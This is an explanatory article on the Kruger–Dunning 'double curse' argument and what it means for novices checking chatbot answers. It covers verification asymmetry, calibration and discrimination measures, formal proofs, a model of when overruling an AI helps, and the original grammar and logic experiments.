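# The double curse of incompetence: why novices struggle to judge AI answers

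## The argument that judging an answer takes the knowledge needed to give it

The double curse of incompetence is an argument in psychology about why people who know little about a subject often fail to notice their mistakes in it. Justin Kruger and David Dunning, psychologists then at Cornell University, argued in 1999 that a person needs the same knowledge to answer a question correctly as to recognize a wrong answer, so someone who lacks that knowledge makes mistakes and cannot recognize them.

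Kruger and Dunning used the argument to explain why people with low scores on a test overestimate their performance more than people with high scores do, a pattern that later writers named the Dunning–Kruger effect. Researchers still dispute how much of that pattern is a statistical by-product. The claim about recognising wrong answers is separate, and it is the one that matters to anyone who asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT a question. A novice (a person with little knowledge of the domain, however intelligent or practised with AI) no longer has to come up with the answer but still has to decide whether to believe it.

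### The steps of the argument

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, explained the idea with grammar. The skills that let people write a grammatical sentence also let them recognise one, and so let them notice a grammatical mistake. Take a writer who believes that "between you and I" is correct English:

1. The writer considers the possible wordings and picks the one that looks best.
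2. Because of the gap in the writer's grammar, the wording that looks best is wrong.
3. Rereading does not help, since the writer checks the sentence against the same mistaken rule.
4. The writer has chosen the best-looking option and found no fault in it, and concludes that the sentence is fine.

Kruger and Dunning's argument relies on people usually choosing the option that seems most reasonable to them. Failing to see an error might by itself only leave a person unsure, but someone who misses an error in the option they thought best will believe they did well. The argument does not depend on vanity, since even a perfectly modest writer who used the wrong rule would believe the same.

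The premise easiest to dispute is that producing an answer and judging it take the same skills. Kruger and Dunning said only that they are "often the very same skills", and in an interview with the magazine Nautilus, *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), Dunning said the danger is greatest where performance and judgement overlap most. In logic they are practically the same thing, but in golf Dunning can tell that a shot was bad because the ball is in the poison ivy. Many answers are likewise easier to check than to produce, and the argument is much weaker for those.

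This argument has had several names. Kruger and Dunning called it the "dual burden" in their 1999 article. With Johnson and Ehrlinger, they switched to "double curse" in *Why People Fail to Recognize Their Own Incompetence* (2003), whose abstract describes poor performers as "doubly cursed". Dunning's long review chapter, *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (2011), uses "double burden" and "double-curse" within a page of each other.

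### From one's own answers to an AI's

The argument in the 1999 article extends to a chatbot's answers because it concerns the skills needed to evaluate competence in a domain, "one's own or anyone else's". Kruger and Dunning predicted that less competent people would be worse at recognising competence in others, and tested this by showing participants their peers' answers to a grammar test. They also predicted that such people would learn little from seeing better answers, because they would not recognise them as better.

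In the grammar example, however, the same gap in knowledge causes the error and keeps the writer from seeing it. A chatbot's errors have other causes. The novice's ignorance can still hide them, but some will be about things the novice happens to know. Dunning described something similar among people in a lecture that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences printed as *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (2026). He said that participants in current experiments are confident in both their right and wrong answers, but another person looking at the answers spots the mistakes.

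How much this should reassure novices depends on what they ask about, and they have good reason to ask about what they don't know. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), a study of researchers using AI outside their main field, describes an "expertise paradox" in which AI was most useful in the researchers' secondary field, where they were also least able to verify its help. These were trained researchers with neighbouring expertise to fall back on, and a true novice would presumably have less.

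The chatbot's user also did not choose the answer from a set of options, so the original explanation of why people feel confident no longer applies. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, suspect that the user's confidence comes from surface features of the text. They cite Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), who found in *How experts and novices judge other people’s knowledgeability from language use* that people without expertise in a topic are worse at assessing the expertise of others. They reason that such people might be especially easy to sway with a long answer or one that expresses no doubt.

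A general readiness to believe may be enough on its own to make novices accept wrong answers. In the Academy lecture, Dunning described giving one group of people a set of scientific headlines, such as "fat contains more calories than pure alcohol", and another group the same headlines reversed. If people had no leaning either way, the shares calling the two versions true would average 50%. For most items the average was well above that. People who knew more science were somewhat better at accepting the true statements, but their main advantage was in rejecting the false ones, which Dunning called "the ability to spot falsity". If that carries over to chatbots, novices will mainly have trouble with wrong answers, and those using a system that is nearly always right may go a long time without noticing a problem.

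The last change is that other people can infer less about a person's competence from their work. Readers used to be able to tell when a novice had written an essay. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a conceptual synthesis with no new data, points out that a novice's essay written with AI help can be indistinguishable from an expert's, because the system supplies part of the competence. Two people can hand in identical work and differ greatly in their ability to find the errors in it. Teachers and employers therefore lose a useful signal. In Koch's model, so do users, who see good work appear and raise their opinion of themselves.

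### Three judgements that are easy to confuse

A student who works through ten tax-law problems with a chatbot can make three kinds of judgement. Deciding whether the answer to problem six is correct is an answer judgement. Estimating how many of the ten they got right with the chatbot's help is an assisted self-assessment, and estimating how many they would get right in an exam without it is an unaided self-assessment. A person can be good at one of these and bad at another. *The generative paradox* (2026) makes a related distinction between the quality of the product, the person's independent capability and the accuracy of their self-knowledge, which can change in different directions.

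The double curse concerns answer judgement directly, and the other two only indirectly. A student who cannot see which of the chatbot's answers are wrong will probably count too many as right, and so overestimate the joint score. But a student who understands none of the answers could still estimate the score well by knowing that the chatbot gets about seven in ten such problems right. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a research institute's summary of two experiments, reports that people did better with ChatGPT and still overestimated how well they had done. This finding about assisted self-assessment fits the double curse, but it does not show that anyone failed to recognise a particular wrong answer.

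The argument applies even less directly to how people judge their own unaided ability. Kruger and Dunning's participants rated themselves after answering questions on their own, so misjudging their answers could distort their ratings. A student who let the chatbot do everything has no answers of their own to judge. If that student overestimates their knowledge of tax law, something else must explain it, perhaps Koch's idea that people infer their ability from the output.

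Being able to judge an answer is also different from being in the habit of checking it. In the student survey in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% endorsed verifying AI output, but students reported less growth in their ability to evaluate its accuracy. One student asks the chatbot for a link to each paper it cites, then checks that the paper exists. This sensible habit catches invented references, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot has described a real paper correctly.

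### How to measure a judgement

Psychologists call much of this metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking (how sure should I be?) and controlling it (should I check, ask again or stop?). Researchers usually measure monitoring by asking people how confident they are and comparing that confidence with their actual accuracy. Different ways of making this comparison can give very different results.

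Imagine that a chatbot has answered ten questions, seven of them correctly, and that three readers state how confident they are in each answer.

| Reader | Confidence in the seven right answers | Confidence in the three wrong answers | Average confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.5 |
| B | 80% | 40% | 68% | 1 |
| C | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.5 |

Overestimation is the estimated score minus the actual score. Reader A's confidence amounts to expecting nine right answers when there are seven, an overestimation of two answers, or 20 percentage points. Some researchers subtract the estimated score from the actual score instead. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a trial that does this with people's predictions of their final test scores, a positive number means that people underestimated themselves.

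Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Steyvers and Peters define it at each level of confidence, so 75% of the answers that someone holds with 75% confidence should be right. This is stricter than getting the average right. Reader B's average confidence of 68% is only two points below the true 70%, but all the answers B held with 80% confidence were right and all those B held with 40% confidence were wrong. B was therefore too cautious about the first group and too trusting of the second. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy at each level, weighted by the number of answers. It is 20 points for Reader A and 26 for Reader B, so B is worse calibrated by this measure.

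That verdict is absurd if the aim is to find the chatbot's mistakes, and this is why researchers also measure discrimination, or metacognitive sensitivity: how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever its average level. The usual statistic is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a correct answer picked at random got higher confidence than an incorrect one picked at random. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives it as

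AUC = C / P

where P is the number of pairs that one can form from a correct and an incorrect answer, and C is the number of those pairs in which the correct answer got the higher confidence. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. Reader B ranks all 21 properly, for an AUC of 1. Readers A and C have nothing but ties, and by convention a tie counts as half, which gives 10.5 out of 21, or 0.5, the score of someone guessing.

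A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a person's confidence is sensible. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes the extreme case of a participant who is 99% confident in wrong answers but still more confident in every right one, which gives a perfect AUC. The AUC also can't be calculated for a person without at least one right and one wrong answer, so *Designing Against Deskilling* had to exclude everyone with a perfect or zero score, including 64 of the 146 people in the group without AI.

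Most studies that use calibration error and AUC apply them to people's confidence in their own answers, or to a language model's confidence in its answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues applied both to people's confidence in an AI's answers, which is the use that measures how well people judge answers.

Reader C is perfectly calibrated but may know nothing about the subject, because it is enough to have heard that this chatbot is right 70% of the time. C cannot tell which three answers are wrong. Reader B can catch every error by rechecking the answers rated 40%, while A and C must check all ten or none. So the double curse, when applied to AI answers, is mainly a claim about discrimination. Good discrimination takes knowledge of the subject, or some other sign of which answers are wrong, but a novice who knows the system's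 track record can still be well calibrated.

### Knowing nothing and knowing a little

Ignorance does not always produce misplaced confidence. Kruger and Dunning acknowledged in 1999 that people must pass a "minimal threshold" of knowledge, theory or experience before they overestimate themselves. Most people know that they cannot translate a Slovenian proverb, for example. Dunning's 2011 chapter develops this threshold into a condition on the whole argument. Hardly anyone would volunteer to perform a triple bypass on a friend, because they have no idea how to begin. But many football fans think they could run the team better than its manager, and some people rewire their house after watching a neighbour do it once. They have fragments of knowledge, which are enough to put together a plausible answer.

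The fragments can even come from a different subject. Dunning calls this "reach-around" knowledge and illustrates it with a survey about products that did not exist. Respondents were more likely to claim some knowledge of Yamijitsu stereos and Barjolet cheeses than of Thompson drill bits, apparently because they could draw on general impressions of Japanese electronics and French cheese but had none that helped with drill bits. In an example from the Academy lecture, Americans asked in which season in the United States the Earth is closest to the Sun are about 80% sure of their answer, but only 15% correctly say winter. Most say summer, presumably because they know that things get hotter nearer a fire.

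The threshold separates two problems people can have in judging a chatbot's answer. Someone who knows no Slovenian can't tell a good translation from a bad one, but they know this and can ask a Slovenian speaker. Someone who is sure the answer is summer has no such warning. If the chatbot wrongly says summer, the answer will seem sensible to them, and if it correctly says winter, they may well decide that it has made a mistake.

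Chatbots may also move people across the threshold. An answer about heart surgery tends to arrive with technical terms, a sequence of steps and reasons for each, the kind of scaffolding Dunning thought people lacked when they admitted they had no idea. This is conjecture, since Dunning's examples concern knowledge that people had picked up beforehand. If it is right, a novice who reads the answer could no longer realize that they can't judge it.

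## Theory: when people can check an answer they could not have produced

For many questions, people can judge an answer without the knowledge needed to produce it. The double curse assumes they cannot, so it does not apply to these questions. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,051, and it replies 83 and 97. Finding that pair by hand means trying one divisor after another, but a schoolchild who does not know how to factor can check it with a single multiplication.

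Researchers use the term "verification asymmetry" for the difference between how hard an answer is to produce and how hard it is to check. When checking is much easier, a novice may be able to catch an AI's errors despite knowing very little about the subject.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

The most famous open question about this asymmetry is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The Axios article *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds. Most computer scientists believe that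 P and NP differ, so that some problems are harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof of an algebraic version of this conjecture. Afterward, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%.

P versus NP, however, covers only the number of steps a check takes, and the double curse is about the knowledge it requires. A novice can check a Sudoku because the rules fit in one sentence: every row, column and box must contain each digit once. If the rules took ten years to learn, a computer could check the grid just as quickly, but the novice couldn't check it at all. An answer that is easier to check than to produce therefore helps novices only when they know how to check it.

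In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei also compares tasks mainly by how long they take. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. The layperson can only check what is visible, such as whether photos load and messages arrive. Someone clicking around the site won't discover that it stores passwords unencrypted or will crash when a million people log in at once, and thinking to look for such problems takes something closer to an engineer's knowledge.

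An answer can be much harder to find than to check, as a mathematical result from July 2026 shows. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It held that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a three-dimensional map for which this fails. As Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* explains, the map has a constant determinant but sends several inputs to the same output, so it can't be reversed.

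A student who has taken multivariable calculus can check the counterexample by calculating the determinant to see that it is constant, then confirming that the map sends two different points to the same result. The blog post *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes a few lines of code for checking it by computer. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked verification dated the day of the announcement.

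The check was this easy because Claude produced the actual map. If it had only reported that the conjecture was false, the student would have had nothing to calculate. Similarly, a reader can verify in a minute that 8,051 is not prime if the chatbot gives its factors. But if the chatbot says only that 8,053 is prime, the reader has to try dividing it by every prime up to 89. Novices can therefore sometimes make an answer checkable by asking for it in a different form.

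Wei is mainly interested in training AI. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, because a system can learn from a huge number of attempts if a computer can score each one quickly and consistently. If Wei is right, this is a problem for novices, because AI systems will improve fastest on tasks with easily checked answers, and a growing share of their mistakes will be on tasks where checking is slow or people disagree about what a good answer is.

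### Mistakes that ordinary people can see

AI models have nonetheless kept making some mistakes that people can easily check. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one AI model had answered wrongly. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Four people answered the original question in each family without tools, and the researchers kept only families in which at least three got it right. The typical question took people about a minute.

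The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to get all four variants right on four tries each, the average fell to 86%. Visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging the direction of an arrow, made up 73% of all wrong answers across the 18 models tested. People who can see the picture need no special training to spot such errors, so the double curse hardly applies.

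People and models also tended to make mistakes on different tasks. The people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for the people but not for the models. This difference helps with checking, because a checker who makes the same mistakes as the AI won't catch them.

People might still miss these errors in practice. Kelly and colleagues asked people to solve the questions themselves, but someone who already has the chatbot's answer may not bother to count the mugs. In 40% of the failures the researchers examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, which is easy to miss at a glance. People were also right only 91% of the time on the questions that made it into the benchmark, so someone who always replaced a top model's answer with their own would get more questions wrong. If their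 count of the mugs differs from the model's, it makes sense to count again.

### When checking is as hard as answering

Other tasks lack this asymmetry. Wei's examples include some data-processing programs, where following someone else's code takes as long as writing one's own. A novice who could not have written the program probably cannot follow it either, so the double curse applies fully.

Checking a medical diagnosis can take much of the knowledge needed to make it. Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a sore, swollen calf that they have pulled a muscle. The symptoms fit, but they would also fit a blood clot. To check the diagnosis, the person has to know that a clot is possible and that an ultrasound scan can distinguish the two. Waiting to see whether the leg gets better is dangerous if it is a clot. In a more extreme case that Wei describes, anyone can propose a diet of nothing but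 bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits a general population.

Long arguments are hard to check because one bad step can ruin them, so the reader has to judge every step. Someone who judges each step correctly 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, has a 37% chance of getting through a hundred steps without misjudging one. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, as Anthropic noted in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), and the people verifying it were specialists. The problem is milder for an ordinary essay, but Wei points out that checking all the facts in one can still take longer than writing it.

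An omission may be harder to catch than an error, because the reader has no wrong statement to question. A chatbot might draft a rental agreement in which every sentence is legally sound but no clause covers who pays for repairs. Someone who doesn't know that rental agreements normally include such a clause won't notice it is missing, however carefully they reread the draft. They need to know what the agreement should contain. A lawyer already knows this, and a novice can sometimes find it in a published checklist.

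### Handing the check to a machine

Computers can now do much of the work of checking a long argument if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. A small program then tests whether each step follows from the ones before it. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this makes it harmless for an AI to invent nonsense while writing a proof, since the checker will reject the result and the AI can try again. Claude's version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, and nobody has to read them all to know that the steps are valid.

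People do have to read the theorem statement at the top of a formal proof. Claude's proof of the algebraic version of P ≠ NP came with 73,000 lines of Lean. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explained in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) that Lean verifies every deduction but can't establish that the formal theorem means the same as the one in the paper, with the same definitions and assumptions. Checking this takes far less reading than checking the proof, but the reader has to know the mathematics well enough to notice a changed definition.

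The same division of labour appears in software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the reusable packages of code that programmers use to build larger programs. The project also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs filled 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Formal verification used to take experts years, and here people can rely on proofs they could not have produced and will never read.

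According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs built from the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, running in a mathematical model of a particular kind of chip and operating system. Within those limits, the programs will finish without crashing, corrupting memory or failing one of their built-in assertions. This doesn't mean the libraries work correctly, since an image library that turned every photograph upside down could meet the same conditions. Someone has to decide whether not crashing is the property they care about, which is hard for a user who doesn't know what else can go wrong with an image library.

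Tolmach and Klaus (2026), two engineers at a verification firm, think in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the main difficulty has become choosing the specification, meaning the formal statement of what the program should do, and the model of the world in which the program does it. Wayne (2026) similarly points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that before people can verify a property, they need to have one to verify.

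*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows how little may have been proved about a program that passes a verifier. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier method for getting an AI to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and ran it on a set of small coding tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% stated no condition that the result had to meet, and only 1.9% tied the proof to a separate specification. The earlier method's worked example also lacks such a condition, but Vempaty and colleagues blame the method less than the way people report such results. A customer who heard that 99% of the programs were "verified" would be misled about what had been proved.

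A specification is not enough either, because a program can satisfy it and still be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only a result of at least zero. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program returns 0, which satisfies the specification. Their own system requires a link to a specification, yet 11.5% of the verified programs on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests.

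A novice who couldn't read or write Dafny could have caught the faulty program by trying it on 5, 3 and 7.

### The checks open to a novice

Most answers come without a formal proof, so novices must rely on more ordinary checks. Each check requires less knowledge than answering the question would, but most still require some.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Where knowledge is needed |
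|---|---|---|---|
| Run the result | Code that crashes, instructions that don't work | Faults that appear later or in other conditions | Deciding which conditions to try |
| Look up a source | Invented references, outdated facts | Exceptions on another page, facts that don't apply to the case | Choosing a source and understanding it |
| Ask again, or ask another AI, and compare | Answers that vary | Errors that all the answers share | Deciding which answer to believe |
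| Try a case with a known answer | Formulas and programs that fail on that case | Errors that don't affect that case | Choosing a case that would expose an error |
| Ask a person who knows | Most kinds of error, including omissions | Anything the novice forgets to mention, and the person's own errors | Recognising who knows |

Whether a user catches an error can depend on which test they choose. A chatbot might supply a spreadsheet formula for converting Fahrenheit to Celsius that subtracts 32 and then halves the result. A user who knows that water freezes at 32°F tries that, gets 0°C, and accepts the formula. If they had tried the boiling point, 212°F, which many people also know, they would have got 90°C instead of 100°C and seen that something was wrong. Experienced programmers face the same problem with harder material. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) warns that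 even formally verified systems can have bugs, and in an earlier post Keles doubts that two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system.

People also test the chatbot itself by asking it a question they can already answer, and if it gets that right, they trust it with the next one. This may give them a rough idea of how often the chatbot is right, but it is a poor guide to whether any particular answer is correct. Among the twelve best models in Kelly and colleagues' study, a model that made a mistake on one of four near-identical questions usually answered the other three correctly on all six tries, so a novice who tested it with one of those three would have been reassured.

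Asking again works when the AI's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. In Kelly and colleagues' strictest test, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. The other half came from questions it got wrong on all six attempts, where asking again would reveal a problem only if the wrong answers differed.

Switching to another AI may work better. In *HumanVQA* (2026), a comparison of people and models on questions about images, at least 85% of participants correctly answered 518 of the questions. All eleven of the strongest models solved 261 of these, and only two were missed by nine or more models. So when one model got an easy question wrong, several others nearly always got it right. But Kelly and colleagues, who deliberately collected questions that models fail, found one question about an image that 15 of 18 models got wrong.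 When models disagree, the user still has to work out which to believe.

Models can also share a gap in their information. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) asked Claude whether most mathematicians had expected the Jacobian conjecture to be true, a couple of days after Alpöge announced a counterexample. Claude replied that the question was mistaken because nobody had found a counterexample. Asking again would probably have produced the same reply, but a web search would have settled the matter.

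Looking up an answer does not always settle whether it is right. If a chatbot tells a freelancer that they can deduct the cost of a home office, and links to the tax authority's website, the freelancer can confirm that the page exists and contains the rule. But whether the rule covers a desk in the corner of a bedroom may depend on a definition several pages away. Wei suggests that a little preparation can sometimes make checking much easier. For example, anyone with the answer key to a mathematics competition can mark an entry. But someone who understood the subject had to write the key, and the novice has to know that it is the right key for the question.

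A person who knows the subject can notice what is missing from an answer, which the other checks mostly can't do. They may ask the patient with the sore calf about recent long flights, which neither the patient nor the chatbot had thought of. But the double curse can also affect the novice's choice of whom to ask, since Bower and colleagues found that people without expertise are also worse at recognising it in others. Qualifications and professional registers help, because they let the novice rely on other people's judgement of who is competent. Researchers have also tried giving non-experts AI-written critiques or a debate between two AI systems, which may help when no expert is available.

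### When overruling the AI makes things worse

A novice who suspects that an answer is wrong can replace it with their own or ask someone else. A simple model illustrates why the choice matters. Its numbers are invented, though experiments have measured how well real people detect wrong answers.

Suppose the AI is right with probability p. A checker flags a share h of its wrong answers (the hit rate) and a share f of its right answers (the false alarm rate). Somebody then replaces every flagged answer with one that is right with probability q. Suppose also that q is the same whether or not the AI was right.

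Accepting everything gives an accuracy of p. Checking adds the wrong answers that the checker flags and somebody then corrects, which come to (1 − p)hq. It subtracts the right answers that the checker flags and somebody then spoils, which come to pf(1 − q). Checking therefore beats accepting everything only if

h / f > p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q)

The right-hand side is the AI's odds of being right divided by the odds that the person supplying the replacement is right. The better the AI is compared with that person, the more selective the flagging has to be.

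Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 85% right, and a novice would get 30% right without it. The novice flags 60% of the AI's wrong answers (90 of 150) and 20% of its right ones (170 of 850). Replacing all the flagged answers with their own corrects 27 and ruins 119, so accuracy falls from 85% to about 76%. The novice was three times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one, which is far better than guessing, but would still have done better to accept every AI answer.

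| Who replaces the flagged answers | q | Lowest useful h/f when p = 0.85 | Lowest useful h/f when p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The novice | 0.3 | 13 | 114 |
| An expert | 0.8 | 1.4 | 12 |
| A stronger expert | 0.95 | 0.3 | 2.6 |

If the novice sends the same 260 flagged answers to an adviser who is right 95% of the time, the adviser corrects about 86 of the 90 wrong answers and makes only 8 or 9 of the 170 right ones wrong. Accuracy rises to nearly 93%. The novice's judgement has not improved, but it is good enough for deciding when to ask for help. At a threshold of 0.3, even flags chosen at random would improve the results, because the adviser is right more often than the AI.

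A better AI leaves less to gain from overruling it or asking an expert. At p = 0.98, the novice would have to be 114 times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one before overruling the AI improved accuracy. With the flags described above, asking the stronger expert would still help, but the expert would have to check 208 answers out of 1,000 for a net gain of one or two correct ones, and few people would go to that trouble.

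Checks that rarely raise a false alarm are the exception. A completed Sudoku with two sevens in the same row is wrong, however good the AI usually is. A check that catches 60% of wrong answers and flags only 0.5% of right ones has a ratio of 120, which is high enough for even the novice to act on at p = 0.98. So a mechanical test, such as multiplying the factors or running the program, can help a novice much more than a feeling that an answer looks odd.

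The model's assumption about q probably overstates how well people do when they overrule the AI, since questions that are hard for the AI will often be hard for them too. If the novice with an overall accuracy of 30% were right on only 10% of the questions the AI gets wrong, and on about 34% of the rest, the threshold at p = 0.85 would rise from 13 to 38. The mugs in *Humanity's First Exam* are the opposite case, in which people do well at things that AI models get wrong.

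The novice can also discard a flagged answer. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, and having no answer does neither, then discarding flagged answers at p = 0.85 is worthwhile once h/f exceeds about 1.9. The novice in the example has an h/f of 3, and so should discard flagged answers if there is nobody to ask.

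## Psychology experiments before chatbots: judging one's own and others' answers

Psychologists have tested whether people who do badly at a task are also bad at judging answers to it. The best-known tests are Studies 3 and 4 in Kruger and Dunning's 1999 article. Students marked other people's work in Study 3 and their own in Study 4. The first two studies, on jokes and logic, only asked students to rate themselves.

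### Marking other people's grammar tests

In Study 3, 84 Cornell undergraduates took a 20-question grammar test. For each question, they decided whether the underlined part of a sentence was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. The bottom quarter got 9.2 questions right on average but thought they had got 12.9.

Four to six weeks later, the 17 students in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter came back to grade five classmates' tests, estimating how many of the 20 questions each classmate had answered correctly. The correlation between their estimates and the true scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, averaged 0.37 for the low scorers and 0.66 for the high scorers. The low scorers were off by an average of about 3.5 questions per test, and the high scorers by about 1.8.

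Students who knew less grammar were therefore worse judges of it, though on average they still gave somewhat higher marks to better tests. Even the high scorers gave marks that were some way from the correct ones.

The evidence is also thin. Only 36 people marked tests, each person's correlation rests on just five tests, and the difference between the two correlations only just reached statistical significance. Kruger and Dunning left out the middle half of the class, so two ordinary students would probably differ less. The two groups' tasks also differed slightly. The average classmate got 13.3 questions right, so the low scorers mostly marked tests better than their own, while the high scorers mostly marked worse ones.

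The marks were also totals, so someone who correctly estimated that a classmate got 12 questions right may have had the wrong 12 in mind. Study 3 therefore can't show what share of the wrong answers the students would have flagged, which is what matters most to someone checking a chatbot.

After the marking, the students looked at their own tests again and re-rated themselves. The low scorers had just seen mostly better work, but they did not lower their ratings, and if anything raised them slightly. The high scorers raised their estimates of their rank. Kruger and Dunning argue that the high scorers had assumed their classmates found the test as easy as they did, and corrected this assumption once they saw their classmates' answers, while the low scorers could not recognize that the other tests were better.

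Pride could also have kept the low scorers' ratings high. In the lecture printed by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Dunning described testing business students on emotional intelligence, telling them their results, and offering them a half-price self-help book on the subject. The book interested 64% of the top quarter but only 20% of the bottom quarter, which Dunning put down to ego. But those students had been told how they did, whereas the grammar students had to work out for themselves that they had done badly.

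### Ten minutes of training in logic

Study 4 tested the argument more directly by giving some students the knowledge they lacked. Kruger and Dunning had 140 undergraduates solve ten versions of a puzzle called the Wason selection task. In one version, four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and students must decide which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other.

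The answer is A and 4. The A breaks the rule if it has an even number on its back, and the 4 breaks it if it has a vowel. Nothing on the back of the 7 or the B could break the rule, because consonants can have odd numbers too. The 7 is tempting because the rule mentions odd numbers.

Someone who misunderstands the puzzle is likely to get all ten versions wrong in the same way. The 37 students in the bottom quarter averaged 0.3 correct answers but thought they had 5.5, while everyone in the top quarter got all ten right. A random half of the 140 students then spent about ten minutes on a packet that taught them how to test such rules, and the rest did an unrelated task. Finally, everyone marked each of their own answers as right or wrong and estimated their score again.

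| Students in the bottom quarter | Trained (19) | Untrained (18) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated score before | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Estimated score after | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| Own answers marked accurately, out of 10 | 9.3 | 3.5 |

This is good evidence that the students had missed their errors because they lacked the knowledge to see them. The packet was assigned at random after the test, so regression to the mean, the main statistical objection to the article's finding of overestimation, can't explain why only the trained students lowered their estimates. The trained students still placed their test scores in the 32nd percentile, although the bottom quarter as a whole averaged the 13th, so they had learned more about their own answers than about everyone else's.

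The marking scores are weak evidence that training helped these students tell right answers from wrong ones, because almost none of their answers were right. Anyone who marked all ten as wrong would have scored about 9.7. The untrained students scored 3.5, worse than coin-tossing, because they marked most of their answers as right. The trained students scored 9.3, which shows that training made students willing to mark wrong answers as wrong.

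Kruger and Dunning also argued that the estimates fell because students had become better at marking, since training no longer predicted overestimation once they controlled for marking accuracy. For the estimated scores, this argument is close to circular, because overestimation and marking accuracy measure nearly the same thing. A student who gets all ten answers wrong but thinks six are right overestimates by six and marks four accurately.

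Dunning's 2011 chapter lists other studies that give better evidence on discrimination. Among students sitting exams, bridge players judging their moves and clinicians making psychiatric diagnoses, stronger performers tended to be better at telling which of their answers were right. The chapter also cites two studies that found no such difference.

Study 4 also implies what Kruger and Dunning called a paradox, that the way to make people see their incompetence is to make them competent. Once the students knew how to solve the puzzles, they could see that they had got them wrong, but by then they presumably no longer needed the warning. (Kruger and Dunning didn't give them new puzzles, so the evidence that they could now solve them is indirect.) The problem is worse when there is more to learn. The students lacked only one idea and could learn it in ten minutes, but nobody can learn tax law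 that quickly to check a chatbot's advice.

Teaching can also make people worse at knowing where their knowledge ends. In the Academy lecture, Dunning described asking students at the end of a course on psychology and law whether they knew certain concepts that the researchers had made up. Eighty-three percent claimed some knowledge of them, far more than in a comparison class, and some of the effect remained two years later. The logic packet taught students to judge ten specific answers, whereas the course seems to have left students with a general feeling of knowing the field, which is less useful for spotting false claims in it.

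### Errors nobody thinks to look for

People can correctly judge every answer they gave and still not know how many they missed. Dunning's 2011 chapter describes an experiment with Deanna Caputo in which participants had three minutes for each of three puzzles in Boggle, a game of finding words in a grid of letters. On average, they thought they had missed 18 words but had actually missed 154, and their guesses were unrelated to the true number.

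Words in Boggle are far easier to check than to find, but this didn't help people notice the words they had missed. They needed the researchers to tell them how many there were. Once told, they lowered their opinion of their ability, and in a follow-up experiment they bet less money on beating another student.

Caputo and Dunning asked psychology graduate students to criticise the methods of four studies, and varied how many flaws they planted. Students who missed more flaws did not rate their own critiques any lower until they learned what they had missed.

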